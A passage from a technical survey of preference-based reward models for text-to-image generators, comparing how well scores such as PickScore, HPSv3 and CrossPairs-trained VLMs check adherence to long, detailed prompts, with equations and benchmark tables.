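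An overall preference mixes beauty, visible flaws and prompt following, and annotators are often told to give prompt following the lowest priority. Wu and colleagues told theirs to rank a more attractive and realistic image above a blurred or distorted one, even if the second matched the prompt better. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a cat with two horns, and the image that showed elf ears instead was to rank first because the other was blurry and badly malformed. Annotators were to rank by prompt following mainly when two images looked about equally good.

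Xu and colleagues likewise told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than the match to the prompt, except when one image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. The users whose choices trained PickScore had no such rule and chose what they liked. Kirstain and colleagues still observed that PickScore often picks a prettier image than CLIP-H does, and that this image is sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

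These are reasonable instructions for finding out which pictures people like, but they make it hard to learn how much a small error matters. If a wrong mug colour lowers people's liking by 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, they would choose the correct image over an otherwise equal one 52.5% of the time. It would take about 1,600 such comparisons to reliably distinguish this preference from chance, and more if the images also differed in lighting and composition. A dense prompt has dozens of details with effects this small.

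Zhang and colleagues' data allow a direct test because annotators judged the same pairs separately for each kind of preference. The figures are each score's pairwise accuracy.

| Score (%) | Overall preference | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| HPSv2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
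| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

All three 2023 models beat CLIP score on overall preference but lose to it by at least seven points on prompt following. Learning what people like seems to have made them worse at following prompts, which matters most when the prompt is dense. The figures in the HPSv2 row may be unreliable, because they are almost identical to those of its predecessor, HPS, in every column, which is unlikely for two separately trained models.

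Separate labels for each kind of preference do not obviously solve the problem either. MPS was trained on the same kind of data as the test, yet it beats plain CLIP score on prompt following by only 1.2 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of preference, the prompt-following model reached 79.7%, below CLIP score.

One likely reason is that the training prompts were short. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts "succinctly in one sentence" and remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, including those about light. The kitchen prompt might be shortened to an elderly woman making tea in a narrow kitchen. The rest of the training prompts were COCO captions, which are also short. The training data therefore included many images with the wrong main subject, but none that matched 57 of a prompt's 60 claims.

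The unedited prompts in DiffusionDB are longer, but much of the extra length describes style. Wu and colleagues found the illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name in about 15% of them and "artstation", an art website, in 28.5%. Such words give little information about what should be in the picture. Wu and colleagues also found that prompts repeated more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic, although Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight in training.

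The images are also a limitation, because they came from generators whose failures were often glaring. Annotators for ImageReward found misshapen or incoherent bodies in about 21% of images. When one image in a pair has such a flaw, annotators can easily judge the pair without checking the details of the prompt.

Most pairs in the later collections also compared images from different generators. Wu and colleagues paired only images from different sources, and only 20% of the pairs in Zhang and colleagues' data came from a single model. A reward's accuracy depends heavily on how much the two generators differ in quality. HPSv2 agreed with people on 98.8% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but on 72.0% of pairs comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. People also agreed with one another less often on the second comparison, 65.2% of the time instead of 93.1%.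 The second comparison is closer to those a reward is used for in training.

### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

If people favour attractive images whatever the prompt, a model trained on their choices should learn to do the same. Liu and colleagues, whose LongAlign method scores a long prompt in segments, separated the part of a CLIP-based preference model's score that doesn't depend on the prompt from the part that does.

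Let $v(x)$ be the image vector and $t(c)$ the text vector, so that the score is $r(x,c)=v(x)\cdot t(c)$. The text vectors of different prompts turn out to point partly in the same direction. Averaging them over a large set of prompts and scaling the result to length 1 gives this common direction $V$:

$$V=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{c}[t(c)]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c}[t(c)]\rVert}$$

Any text vector then splits into a component along $V$ and a remainder $t^{\perp}(c)$ at right angles to it, and the score splits in the same way:

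$$r(x,c)=\underbrace{v(x)\cdot t^{\perp}(c)}_{\text{text-relevant}}+\underbrace{\eta(c)\,v(x)\cdot V}_{\text{text-irrelevant}},\qquad \eta(c)=t(c)\cdot V$$

$\eta(c)$ is constant across images made from one prompt, so the second term ranks them by $v(x)\cdot V$, which depends only on the image. Liu and colleagues found $\eta$ above 0.4 for CLIP and above 0.6 for PickScore.

The images with the highest and lowest values of $v(x)\cdot V$ show what the second term measures. In the preference models, the high-scoring images had rich detail and well-organised layouts, while the low-scoring ones were dull or had large blank areas. In the original CLIP, the term was close to zero and the high-scoring images had no obvious feature in common. Preference training had turned this common direction into a measure of how good an image looks.

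Another test paired images with texts that belonged to other images. CLIP scored these mismatched pairs near zero, but PickScore scored them fairly high. Without their text-irrelevant part, PickScore's scores also fell to nearly zero.

In one test, each model had to find the image that matched a detailed caption among 5,000 images. Removing the second term from the score raised the share of correct matches from 54.0% to 67.6% for PickScore and from 42.3% to 67.9% for HPSv2. With the full score, an attractive image can outrank the right one for many different captions. But CLIP-H, the network from which both models started, reached 85.8% with its own common direction removed, so the text-relevant part had also become weaker in both models. This agrees with the results on Zhang and colleagues' data.

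The same effect could mislead training on the kitchen prompt. Suppose $\eta=0.6$ and the generator makes two pictures:

| | Text-relevant part | $v(x)\cdot V$ | Full score | Score with the second term at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prettier, no bicycle | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.104 |
| Plainer, with bicycle | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.115 |

The full score favours the picture without the bicycle. The last column applies Liu and colleagues' remedy, which multiplies the text-irrelevant part by a factor $\omega$:

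$$r_\omega(x,c)=v(x)\cdot t^{\perp}(c)+\omega\,\eta(c)\,v(x)\cdot V$$

They backpropagated the gradient of this reward into the generator. With $\omega=1$, which gives the ordinary score, the images developed similar patterns regardless of the prompt, and with $\omega=0$ their quality was poor. Of the values they tried, 0.3 worked best, though they caution that the best value may depend on the generator and the training method.

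LongAlign also needed a preference model that could handle long text. Averaging PickScore's vectors over a caption's sentences cut its share of correct matches from 54.0% to 31.8%. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Denscore on PickScore's data together with long descriptions written by a vision-language model. The text-relevant part of Denscore found the right image for 91.9% of captions. But the human choices were still the original ones, which people had made while looking at a short prompt.

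The researchers first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on long captions, then with the reweighted Denscore as the reward. Besides the reward, the results below include FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and VQAScore, a separate measure of prompt following.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID | Text-relevant part of Denscore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
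| Original | 24.96 | 29.20 | 84.57 |
| After training on long captions | 20.09 | 31.29 | 86.18 |
| After 1,250 steps on the reward | 19.63 | 32.83 | 87.11 |
| After 3,750 steps on the reward | 24.28 | 35.26 | 87.24 |

Long captions account for more of the gain in VQAScore than the reward does. The last 2,500 steps raised the text-relevant part of the reward by 2.4 points but VQAScore by only 0.13, and FID returned almost to its original level. So even the reweighted score seems to have stopped being a useful guide at some point in those steps.

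The reward helped more on very long prompts. At about 500 tokens, the captions raised VQAScore from 81.1 to 84.3, and the reward then raised it to 87.2. GPT-4o's comparisons of 1,000 images also favoured the trained generator over the alternatives. But the text-relevant part of the reward is still a product of two vectors, which makes it weak at binding, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with complex dependencies between their parts remain unsolved.

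### Is unrequested detail an error?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scores built on CLIP and BLIP, including PickScore and ImageReward, undervalue richly detailed images. These scores tend to be higher for a plain image that just covers the prompt than for a better one with much more in it. Training a strong generator on them would then make its images less detailed.

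Ba and colleagues explain this by dividing the information in an image, $I(v)$, into the part it shares with the text, $I(v;t)$, and the rest. They then approximate CLIP score as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. The score is 1 if the image contains nothing else, but it falls to $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 16}=0.5$ if the image contains 16 units in total, even though nothing the prompt asked for is missing. The formula is an analogy, not a derivation, and real differences are likely to be far smaller, but it shows how extra content can dilute a similarity score.

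The complaint concerns complex images scored against simple prompts, so whether the lower score is a fault depends on what the user meant by the short prompt. Someone who types "a cat on a chair" has left the room, the light and the style open, and will probably be happy with a well-furnished room. Scoring a bare background higher doesn't match what people like in that case. But if the image adds a second cat or a crowd, a lower score is correct. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for judging the match to the prompt explicitly included redundant as well as missing content. A single similarity score can't distinguish a welcome addition from an unwanted one.

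When a prompt is dense, the user has asked for most of the detail in the image, so there is less reason to penalise it. But PickScore and HPSv2 cut the prompt at 77 tokens, so they score any detail requested after that point as if the user had not asked for it.

To build a new score, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then used state-of-the-art generators to make images from the enriched prompts. Each original prompt then had three images: the one the user rejected, the one the user chose, and the new one. They assumed that the new image was always the best.

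Their ICT score (for "image-contained-text") is meant to measure how fully an image contains what the text describes, without penalising anything beyond it. For the two older images, the training target is the CLIP similarity divided by a threshold $\theta$ and capped at 1:

$$C(x,c)=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(x,c)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a similarity of 0.27 gives a target of 0.9, and a similarity of 0.30 or more gives 1. The rejected image's target cannot exceed the chosen one's. The new image always gets 1, for both the original and the enriched prompt. Ba and colleagues trained CLIP to predict these targets. They also trained a second model, HP, which judges the image without the text, and multiplied the two outputs to get the ICT-HP score.

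The table gives the share of cases in which each score ranked the images in the expected order.

| Score (%) | Chosen image above rejected image | New image above chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 |

In the second column, all four older scores are higher for the new image more often than not, and PickScore is higher three times out of four. The column therefore does not show a general penalty for richer images. But the new images also came from better generators, and their higher quality could outweigh such a penalty.

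Only the first column uses recorded human choices. On those, ICT does no better than CLIP score and about ten points worse than PickScore, which has the advantage of training on Pick-a-Pic. The second column assumes that the new image is always best, so a model could reach the perfect results there by recognising the look of a newer generator.

ICT, used as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, avoided the collapse that Ba and colleagues saw with plain CLIP score. They measured detail by how well the images compress as JPEG files, and visual appeal with an automatic aesthetic score. Training with CLIP score lowered detail from 313 to 280 and the aesthetic score from 6.29 to 5.18. Training with ICT raised detail to 321 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged at 6.29. Neither measure depends on the prompt, so these results don't show whether the trained generator followed prompts any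 better.

The training targets are themselves a problem for dense prompts. The image generated from an enriched prompt counts as a perfect match to that prompt even if the generator left out half of the requested content, as generators in Jiao and colleagues' tests often did. Training on such targets teaches the model not to penalize an image for missing a requested object, such as a bicycle.

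## HPSv3: a larger model trained on human preferences

PickScore and HPSv2 cut off every prompt at 77 tokens, and their training images came mostly from generators of 2022 and 2023. HPSv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues released in August 2025, addresses both limits. It starts from a much larger network, a VLM, and adds newer images and some much longer prompts to the training data. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a paper on a family of models for robotics and other physical tasks, reports HPSv3 scores as its measure of how much people would like the images.

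### From image and prompt to a score

HPSv3 computes a score in four steps:

1. The image and the whole prompt go into Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with about seven billion parameters.
2. The VLM processes the words and the image together and produces features that depend on both.
3. A small network, the scoring head, turns these features into two numbers, $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
4. The two numbers define a Gaussian, or bell curve, for the score $r$, with its centre at $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$.

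Earlier preference models output a single number. Ma and colleagues added the spread because annotators are inconsistent, so some labels are doubtful or wrong. The probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both curves:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)\big],\qquad r_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

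The loss is $-\log P$ for the choice that people made. A standard approximation makes the effect of the spread easier to see:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)\approx\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the scores of two kitchen pictures differed by 0.8, and the first had a 69% chance of winning. If each score has a spread of 2, that chance falls to about 60%. When the label favours the second picture, the loss is then 0.91 instead of 1.17, so training can reduce the loss on a doubtful pair by widening the spreads without changing the means. But wider spreads also raise the loss from 0.37 to 0.52 when the label agrees with the means.

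This loss raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points over the ordinary loss on four test sets. The predicted spread may not help a generator trained on the score, though, because the example code on the *HPSv3* release page uses only $\mu$, so an uncertain high score counts as much as a confident one.

The VLM accepts texts of thousands of tokens, so prompts are no longer cut at 77. It can also compare individual words with parts of the image, which CLIP's design rules out. Small details are still a problem, because Ma and colleagues trained on images reduced to 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, a detail 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to about 9 pixels, which is twice what CLIP gets but still very few pixels for the lettering on a small sign.

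### The comparisons behind it

Ma and colleagues' dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.17 million comparisons and 1.08 million images. The images include 57,759 real photographs, images from users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and the output of 16 generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A VLM captioned the photographs, and the generators then made images from the captions.

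Some of these captions are long enough to count as dense prompts. One describes a wheat field in about 130 words, but many of those words are remarks that nobody could check against an image, such as the composition being "simple yet striking". Another describes the colours, roofs and headlamps of three vintage cars, and is much closer to the kitchen prompt.

HPSv3 was not trained on HPDv3 alone.

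| Source of HPSv3's training pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New comparisons for HPDv3 | 652,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 |
| Filtered from HPSv2's dataset | 250,000 |
| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 |
| ImageReward's dataset | 120,000 |

About 47% of the pairs therefore come from the older collections, with their older images and mostly short prompts.

For the new comparisons, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, they had to agree with a panel of artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. On average, 76.5% of annotators agreed on a pair, up from 59.9% in HPSv2's dataset. Of the new pairs, Ma and colleagues trained only on those with a confidence of at least 0.95. This confidence depends on the annotators' measured ability, so it can be much higher than the share of annotators who agreed. In a sample record on the release page, the confidence is 0.9999907 even though 7 of the 19 annotators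 disagreed with the label.

Each label also still combines several criteria into one choice. The guidelines listed prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and coherence, and the instruction shown to annotators told them to consider more than the match between text and image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single overall judgment gives no information about separate qualities.

Annotators also probably didn't check long prompts in detail. Ma and colleagues report average times of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds for two pairs, but reading the kitchen prompt alone takes about 27 seconds at 240 words per minute. Anyone working at that pace would probably miss the chipped rim, though two pairs are a tiny sample and their prompts may have been short.

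Ma and colleagues chose the photographs for their looks, and the captions describe them, so the photograph in a pair is usually both the more attractive image and the better match for the caption. A network can therefore predict the human choice in such a pair by recognising a good photograph, without comparing the image with the caption.

### Accuracy against the earlier models

On three of four test sets, HPSv3 picks the image people preferred more often than any earlier model does.

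| Score (pairwise accuracy, %) | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| CLIP-H | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |

HPSv3's lead is large only on HPDv3, where it has the advantage of training on similar pairs. Neither the larger network nor the new data alone explains the lead. When Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture only on Pick-a-Pic, it reached 70.6% on that dataset's test set, almost exactly PickScore's result. Trained only on HPSv2's data, it reached 82.3% on HPDv2, slightly below HPSv2. CLIP-H trained on the full mix reached only 63.5% on HPDv3, and a smaller VLM with two billion parameters reached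 66.3%.

The aesthetic predictor in the table scores the image without the prompt. It still beats CLIP-H by 11 points on HPDv3, where CLIP-H does no better than guessing. People's choices in this dataset evidently depend much more on how an image looks than on the kind of prompt match CLIP measures.

The same is true when the scores rank whole generators. Ma and colleagues compared each score's ranking of 11 generators with a human ranking. The rank correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. The aesthetic predictor reached 0.76, so a score can approximate the human ranking of generators fairly well without using the prompts.

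A model can therefore score higher on HPSv3 than another and still follow prompts less accurately. On Ma and colleagues' 12,000 test prompts, FLUX.1-dev has an average HPSv3 score of 10.43 and Gemini 2.0 Flash has 9.21. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on long prompts, Gemini was more accurate than FLUX.1-dev in five of six categories of detail. The two tests used different prompts, but the results are consistent with HPSv3 giving a lot of weight to how an image looks.

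*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a clear example of this bias. For a prompt that asks for a vintage black-and-white film look, HPSv3 scored a colour image at 10.953 and a black-and-white one at 9.276. Ignoring the spreads, that difference corresponds to a predicted 84% chance that people would prefer the colour image. Training on HPSv3 passed the bias on to a model that chooses the generator's settings. For most settings, training raised the win rate as judged by HPSv3 but lowered it as judged by Gemini. The paper suggests having a VLM check the match to the prompt first and using HPSv3 only to judge aesthetics.

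Ma and colleagues' own training results are more favourable. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with each of four rewards. With HPSv2, the generator often added accessories and light effects that the prompt had not mentioned. With HPSv3, it did this far less often and produced more natural colours. They judged this by looking at sample images, mostly from prompts of a sentence or less, and reported no measurements of prompt following.

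### One image and two captions

In a pair of images, looks and prompt following vary together. To separate them, Su and colleagues at Stanford kept the image fixed and changed the text. Each test item consists of an image, a right caption $c_w$ and a wrong caption $c_l$. A reward passes if

$$r(x,c_w)>r(x,c_l)$$

Guessing gives 50%. The image is the same on both sides, so its attractiveness alone can't decide the result.

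The researchers built the items from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground uses two captions that arrange the same things differently. The wrong captions in SugarCrepe add, replace or swap a detail. WhatsUp tests positions, CVBench relations and counts, and CountBench counts up to ten. They also tested a plain VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by asking whether the image was a good image of the caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

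| Test (accuracy, %) | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Plain VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, detail added | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, detail replaced | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe, details swapped | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| CVBench, relations | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
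| WhatsUp, positions | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CVBench, counts | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| Average of the eight | 68.2 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| Human preference (ImageReward test set) | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.6 |

HPSv3 is far better at relations and positions than the older scores, which are close to chance on both. But it does worse than all four when the wrong caption adds or replaces a detail. With an added detail, the text mentions something the image doesn't show, as it does when a generator leaves out the bicycle. HPSv3 gives the wrong caption the higher score in about one case in five.

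The plain VLM beats HPSv3 on every visual test except CountBench, by 12.9 points on average. But it predicts human preferences slightly worse than CLIP does, so using it unchanged would lose most of the benefit of preference training.

The caption test may be somewhat unfair to preference models. Their training compares images only within one prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different texts compare. If a model gives higher scores to longer captions, for example, it will fail many items that add a detail to the caption. It could still rank the images for each prompt correctly, which is all that group-relative training requires. A poor result on this test is therefore a warning that has to be confirmed by tests on pairs of images.

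### Which model did HPSv3 start from?

Su and colleagues attribute the 12.9-point difference to preference training, assuming that HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) names the same model. But Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, and the training configuration on the release page confirms this. The page's metadata lists a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may have caused the confusion.

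The measured loss could therefore come from both the preference training and a weaker starting model. Qwen, which develops both VLMs, reports that the newer one leads by about two to four points on several video tests. Video tests are only a rough guide to performance on captions, but if the gap on captions is similar, preference training still accounts for most of the loss.

Su and colleagues' own training runs give better evidence, because the starting model is known. They trained a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 pairs from ImageReward's dataset. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The visual average of another small VLM, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. So preference training does weaken visual understanding, by about seven points in these two models, but the size of the effect in HPSv3 is still uncertain.

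### Three remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried to prevent the loss by changing how Qwen3-2B learns from the preference pairs. In their standard setup, they trained the last nine layers of the language network and a new scoring head, and kept the image encoder fixed.

Low-rank tuning (LoRA) restricts how far the weights can move. It keeps the original weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction made from two thin matrices:

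$$W'=W+BA$$

With a rank of 8, $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows, so the correction has far fewer free parameters than $W$. This preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy somewhat. A rank of 2, or training only the last four layers, preserved a little more visual understanding and lowered preference accuracy a little further. None of these versions came close to the original model in visual understanding. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because visual understanding was even worse early in training than later.

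Weight merging takes a weighted average of the original and the trained model:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

Researchers have used merging elsewhere to recover lost abilities. Here preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda=1$, which is the trained model without merging. Visual understanding scores were lower than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would give, and were especially poor when $\lambda$ was small. One possible reason is that every merged model used the trained model's scoring head, which doesn't fit the features of a network close to the original.

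For the third remedy, the researchers removed the scoring head and trained the probability of "Yes" directly on the preference pairs. This preserved most of the visual understanding, but preference accuracy was about two points lower than with a scoring head. The form of the loss probably contributes to the lower accuracy. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer one image cannot exceed 73%, however obvious the choice.

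### CrossPairs

Changing the training data worked better. Su and colleagues also trained on examples in the same format as their test. Each example, called a CrossPair, has one image, a correct caption and an incorrect one.

To see why this helps, split the reward, much as Liu and colleagues did, into a part that ignores the prompt, $a(x)$, and a part that depends on the match, $m(x,c)$. For an ordinary preference pair, the loss depends on

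$$a(x_w)-a(x_l)+m(x_w,c)-m(x_l,c)$$

Training can reduce this loss through $a$ alone, by raising the scores of attractive images. In a CrossPair, both terms contain the same image, so $a(x)$ cancels and leaves

$$m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l)$$

The only way to reduce the loss is then to distinguish the right caption from the wrong one.

The researchers converted five existing datasets into 37,444 CrossPairs, about 24% of the final training mix, without collecting new human labels. They swapped attributes between objects in computer-generated scenes, reversed relations such as left and right, and changed counts by one. One dataset contributed captions with swapped colours, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid".

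The table compares the result with other rewards. VQAScore uses a VLM's probability of answering "Yes", without preference training. UnifiedReward generates a grade. Its "Think" version was trained only to compare two images, but here it was used to grade single images.

| Reward (accuracy, %) | Human preference | Visual tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 79.2 |
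| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 77.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-2B, no further training | 55.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, with CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 |

CrossPairs recovered almost all the lost visual understanding without lowering preference accuracy. On CVBench, accuracy on counting questions rose to 71.7%, above the original 60.4%, but accuracy on relation questions fell to 74.5%, lower than even that of the version trained only on preference pairs. On SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 points lost.

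The format of the examples also mattered. When the researchers used the same five datasets in an ordinary question-answering format alongside the preference pairs, the visual average was 82.2% and preference accuracy was 65.2%.

These visual tests closely resemble the CrossPairs, so the more important test uses two images generated from the same prompt, where people have marked the one that matches it better. On such pairs from MJ-Bench, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting and from 61.5% to 68.4% on actions, although none of the altered captions targeted actions. These gains confirm that the weakness is not only an effect of comparing scores across captions.

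### Effects on generators

Su and colleagues then used each reward to select the best of 50 images and checked the selections with GenEval, whose prompts specify objects, colours, counts and positions.

| Reward used for selection (GenEval, %) | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
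| VQAScore | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |

The model with CrossPairs leads on both generators, though with only four candidates its lead is within the noise. HPSv3 does well on the weaker generator, SD-Turbo, but on FLUX.1-Schnell it is no better than CLIP.

CrossPairs had a much larger effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, with eight images per prompt. When the reward was trained only on preference pairs, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With CrossPairs, it rose steadily to 61.5%. The two rewards had differed only slightly when used for selection, so testing selection alone would not have revealed most of the problem.

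Su and colleagues report an average gain over the other rewards, across generators, of 4.0% for selection and 5.5% for reinforcement learning. They ran Stable Diffusion with few denoising steps and without guidance, which gives poor images to begin with, so the gain may be smaller for a generator run with normal settings.

In one of their sample images, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. One would expect this kind of error if HPSv3 had learned to favour the look of a good photograph.

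### From short captions to dense prompts

All these tests use short texts. GenEval's prompts are phrases such as "a photo of four stop signs", and most of the captions describe one or two objects, so we can only infer whether the results apply to dense prompts. Direct tests of HPSv3 against human judgments on such prompts seem to be rare or nonexistent, and Ma and colleagues do not report accuracy by prompt length.

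HPSv3 may do better on long prompts than these tests suggest, because its training included long captions, while Su and colleagues' own models learned preferences only from ImageReward's shorter prompts. But for those long captions, people still chose the image they preferred overall, probably quickly, so training on their choices does little to make the network check every object. If HPSv3 often fails to detect a missing object when the caption is one sentence long, it is unlikely to be more reliable when that object is one of 17.

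## How well the scores agree with people on long prompts

Most of the evidence so far comes from how the scores work or from tests on short texts. Two benchmarks from late 2025 compare several of the scores directly with human judgements of images made from long prompts. One compares pairs of images by how well they follow the prompt, and the other checks each image against the separate parts of its prompt.

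### Choosing between two images

To build their test set, LPG-Bench, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand each of 200 hand-picked themes into a prompt of at least 250 words, covering the subject, setting, composition, light, style and mood. People then edited the prompts. Some of the text can't be checked against an image, such as the distant hum of machinery in a prompt about an astronaut tending a garden in an abandoned space station.

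Thirteen generators, including Qwen-Image, GPT Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, each made one image per prompt, for a total of 2,600. Fifteen trained annotators compared images for the same prompt and chose the one that followed it better, or declared a tie. They checked the main subjects, setting and actions first, then details such as positions and style. Beauty did not count, although it does in the labels used to train most preference models.

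Each prompt had 13 images, which form 78 pairs, for a total of 15,600 pairs across all prompts. An image won a pair if it got at least 10 of the 15 votes, or if at least eight annotators had a preference and three-quarters of those chose it. Three experts decided the remaining pairs. In total, 12,832 pairs had a winner.

| Score | Built on | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | CLIP | 47.80 |
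| CLIP score | CLIP | 48.51 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 49.28 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 49.40 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 50.83 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | BLIP-2, trained on ratings of separate prompt elements | 52.01 |
| BLIP2Score | BLIP-2 | 53.59 |
| VQAScore | VLM, probability of "Yes" | 58.20 |
| LMM4LMM | VLM trained to grade images | 59.20 |

All four scores built on CLIP did slightly worse than guessing. PickScore reached 70.5% on its own test set of mostly short prompts, though that test measured overall preference. The two VLM-based scores did better than the CLIP-based ones but still chose the wrong image in about two of every five pairs. Wang and colleagues' own TIT-Score, which compares the prompt with a VLM's description of the image, reached 66.5% in its best version.

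The evaluation also included VLMs that graded each image directly. Eight open models had accuracies between 4.1% and 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 56.5%. The low accuracies are probably due to ties, where a VLM gave both images the same grade and the evaluation counted this as an error. It is less likely that the VLMs consistently preferred the wrong image, since a grader that did so 96% of the time would be nearly perfect with its choices reversed. If so, the grades were too coarse to separate the images.

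### How far above 50% is better than guessing?

Wang and colleagues calculate that an accuracy above 50.73% is significantly better than guessing. They treat each pair as an independent coin toss, so that a guesser would exceed the line only one time in twenty:

$$0.5+1.645\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{12{,}832}}\approx 0.5073$$

By this standard, ImageReward is only slightly better than guessing. But the pairs are not independent. Each image can appear in 12 of them, so a score that overrates one poor image can get all 12 wrong.

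The size of this effect is easy to work out for a score that puts the images in random order. Among $k$ images, the number of pairs in the right order then has a variance of

$$\frac{k(k-1)(2k+5)}{72}$$

For 13 images the variance is 67.2, compared with 19.5 for 78 independent coin tosses. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.9 times as large, which raises the line to about 51.4%. ImageReward falls below it.

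The same 13 generators also produced the images for every prompt, so a score that favours the look of one generator can repeat the same mistake or lucky success 200 times. If people ranked the generators in the same order for every prompt, and the score also kept to one order of its own, the 200 prompts would provide no more information than one. A score unrelated to prompt following would then typically come out about ten points above or below 50%. The real results vary from prompt to prompt, so the uncertainty must be smaller than this, but it could still be several points.

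The difference between 47.80% for MPS and 52.01% for FGA-BLIP2 could therefore be due to chance. MPS got fewer than half the pairs right, yet its average rank correlation with people was slightly positive, at 0.03. VQAScore and LMM4LMM beat guessing by eight or nine points, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Ranking the generators

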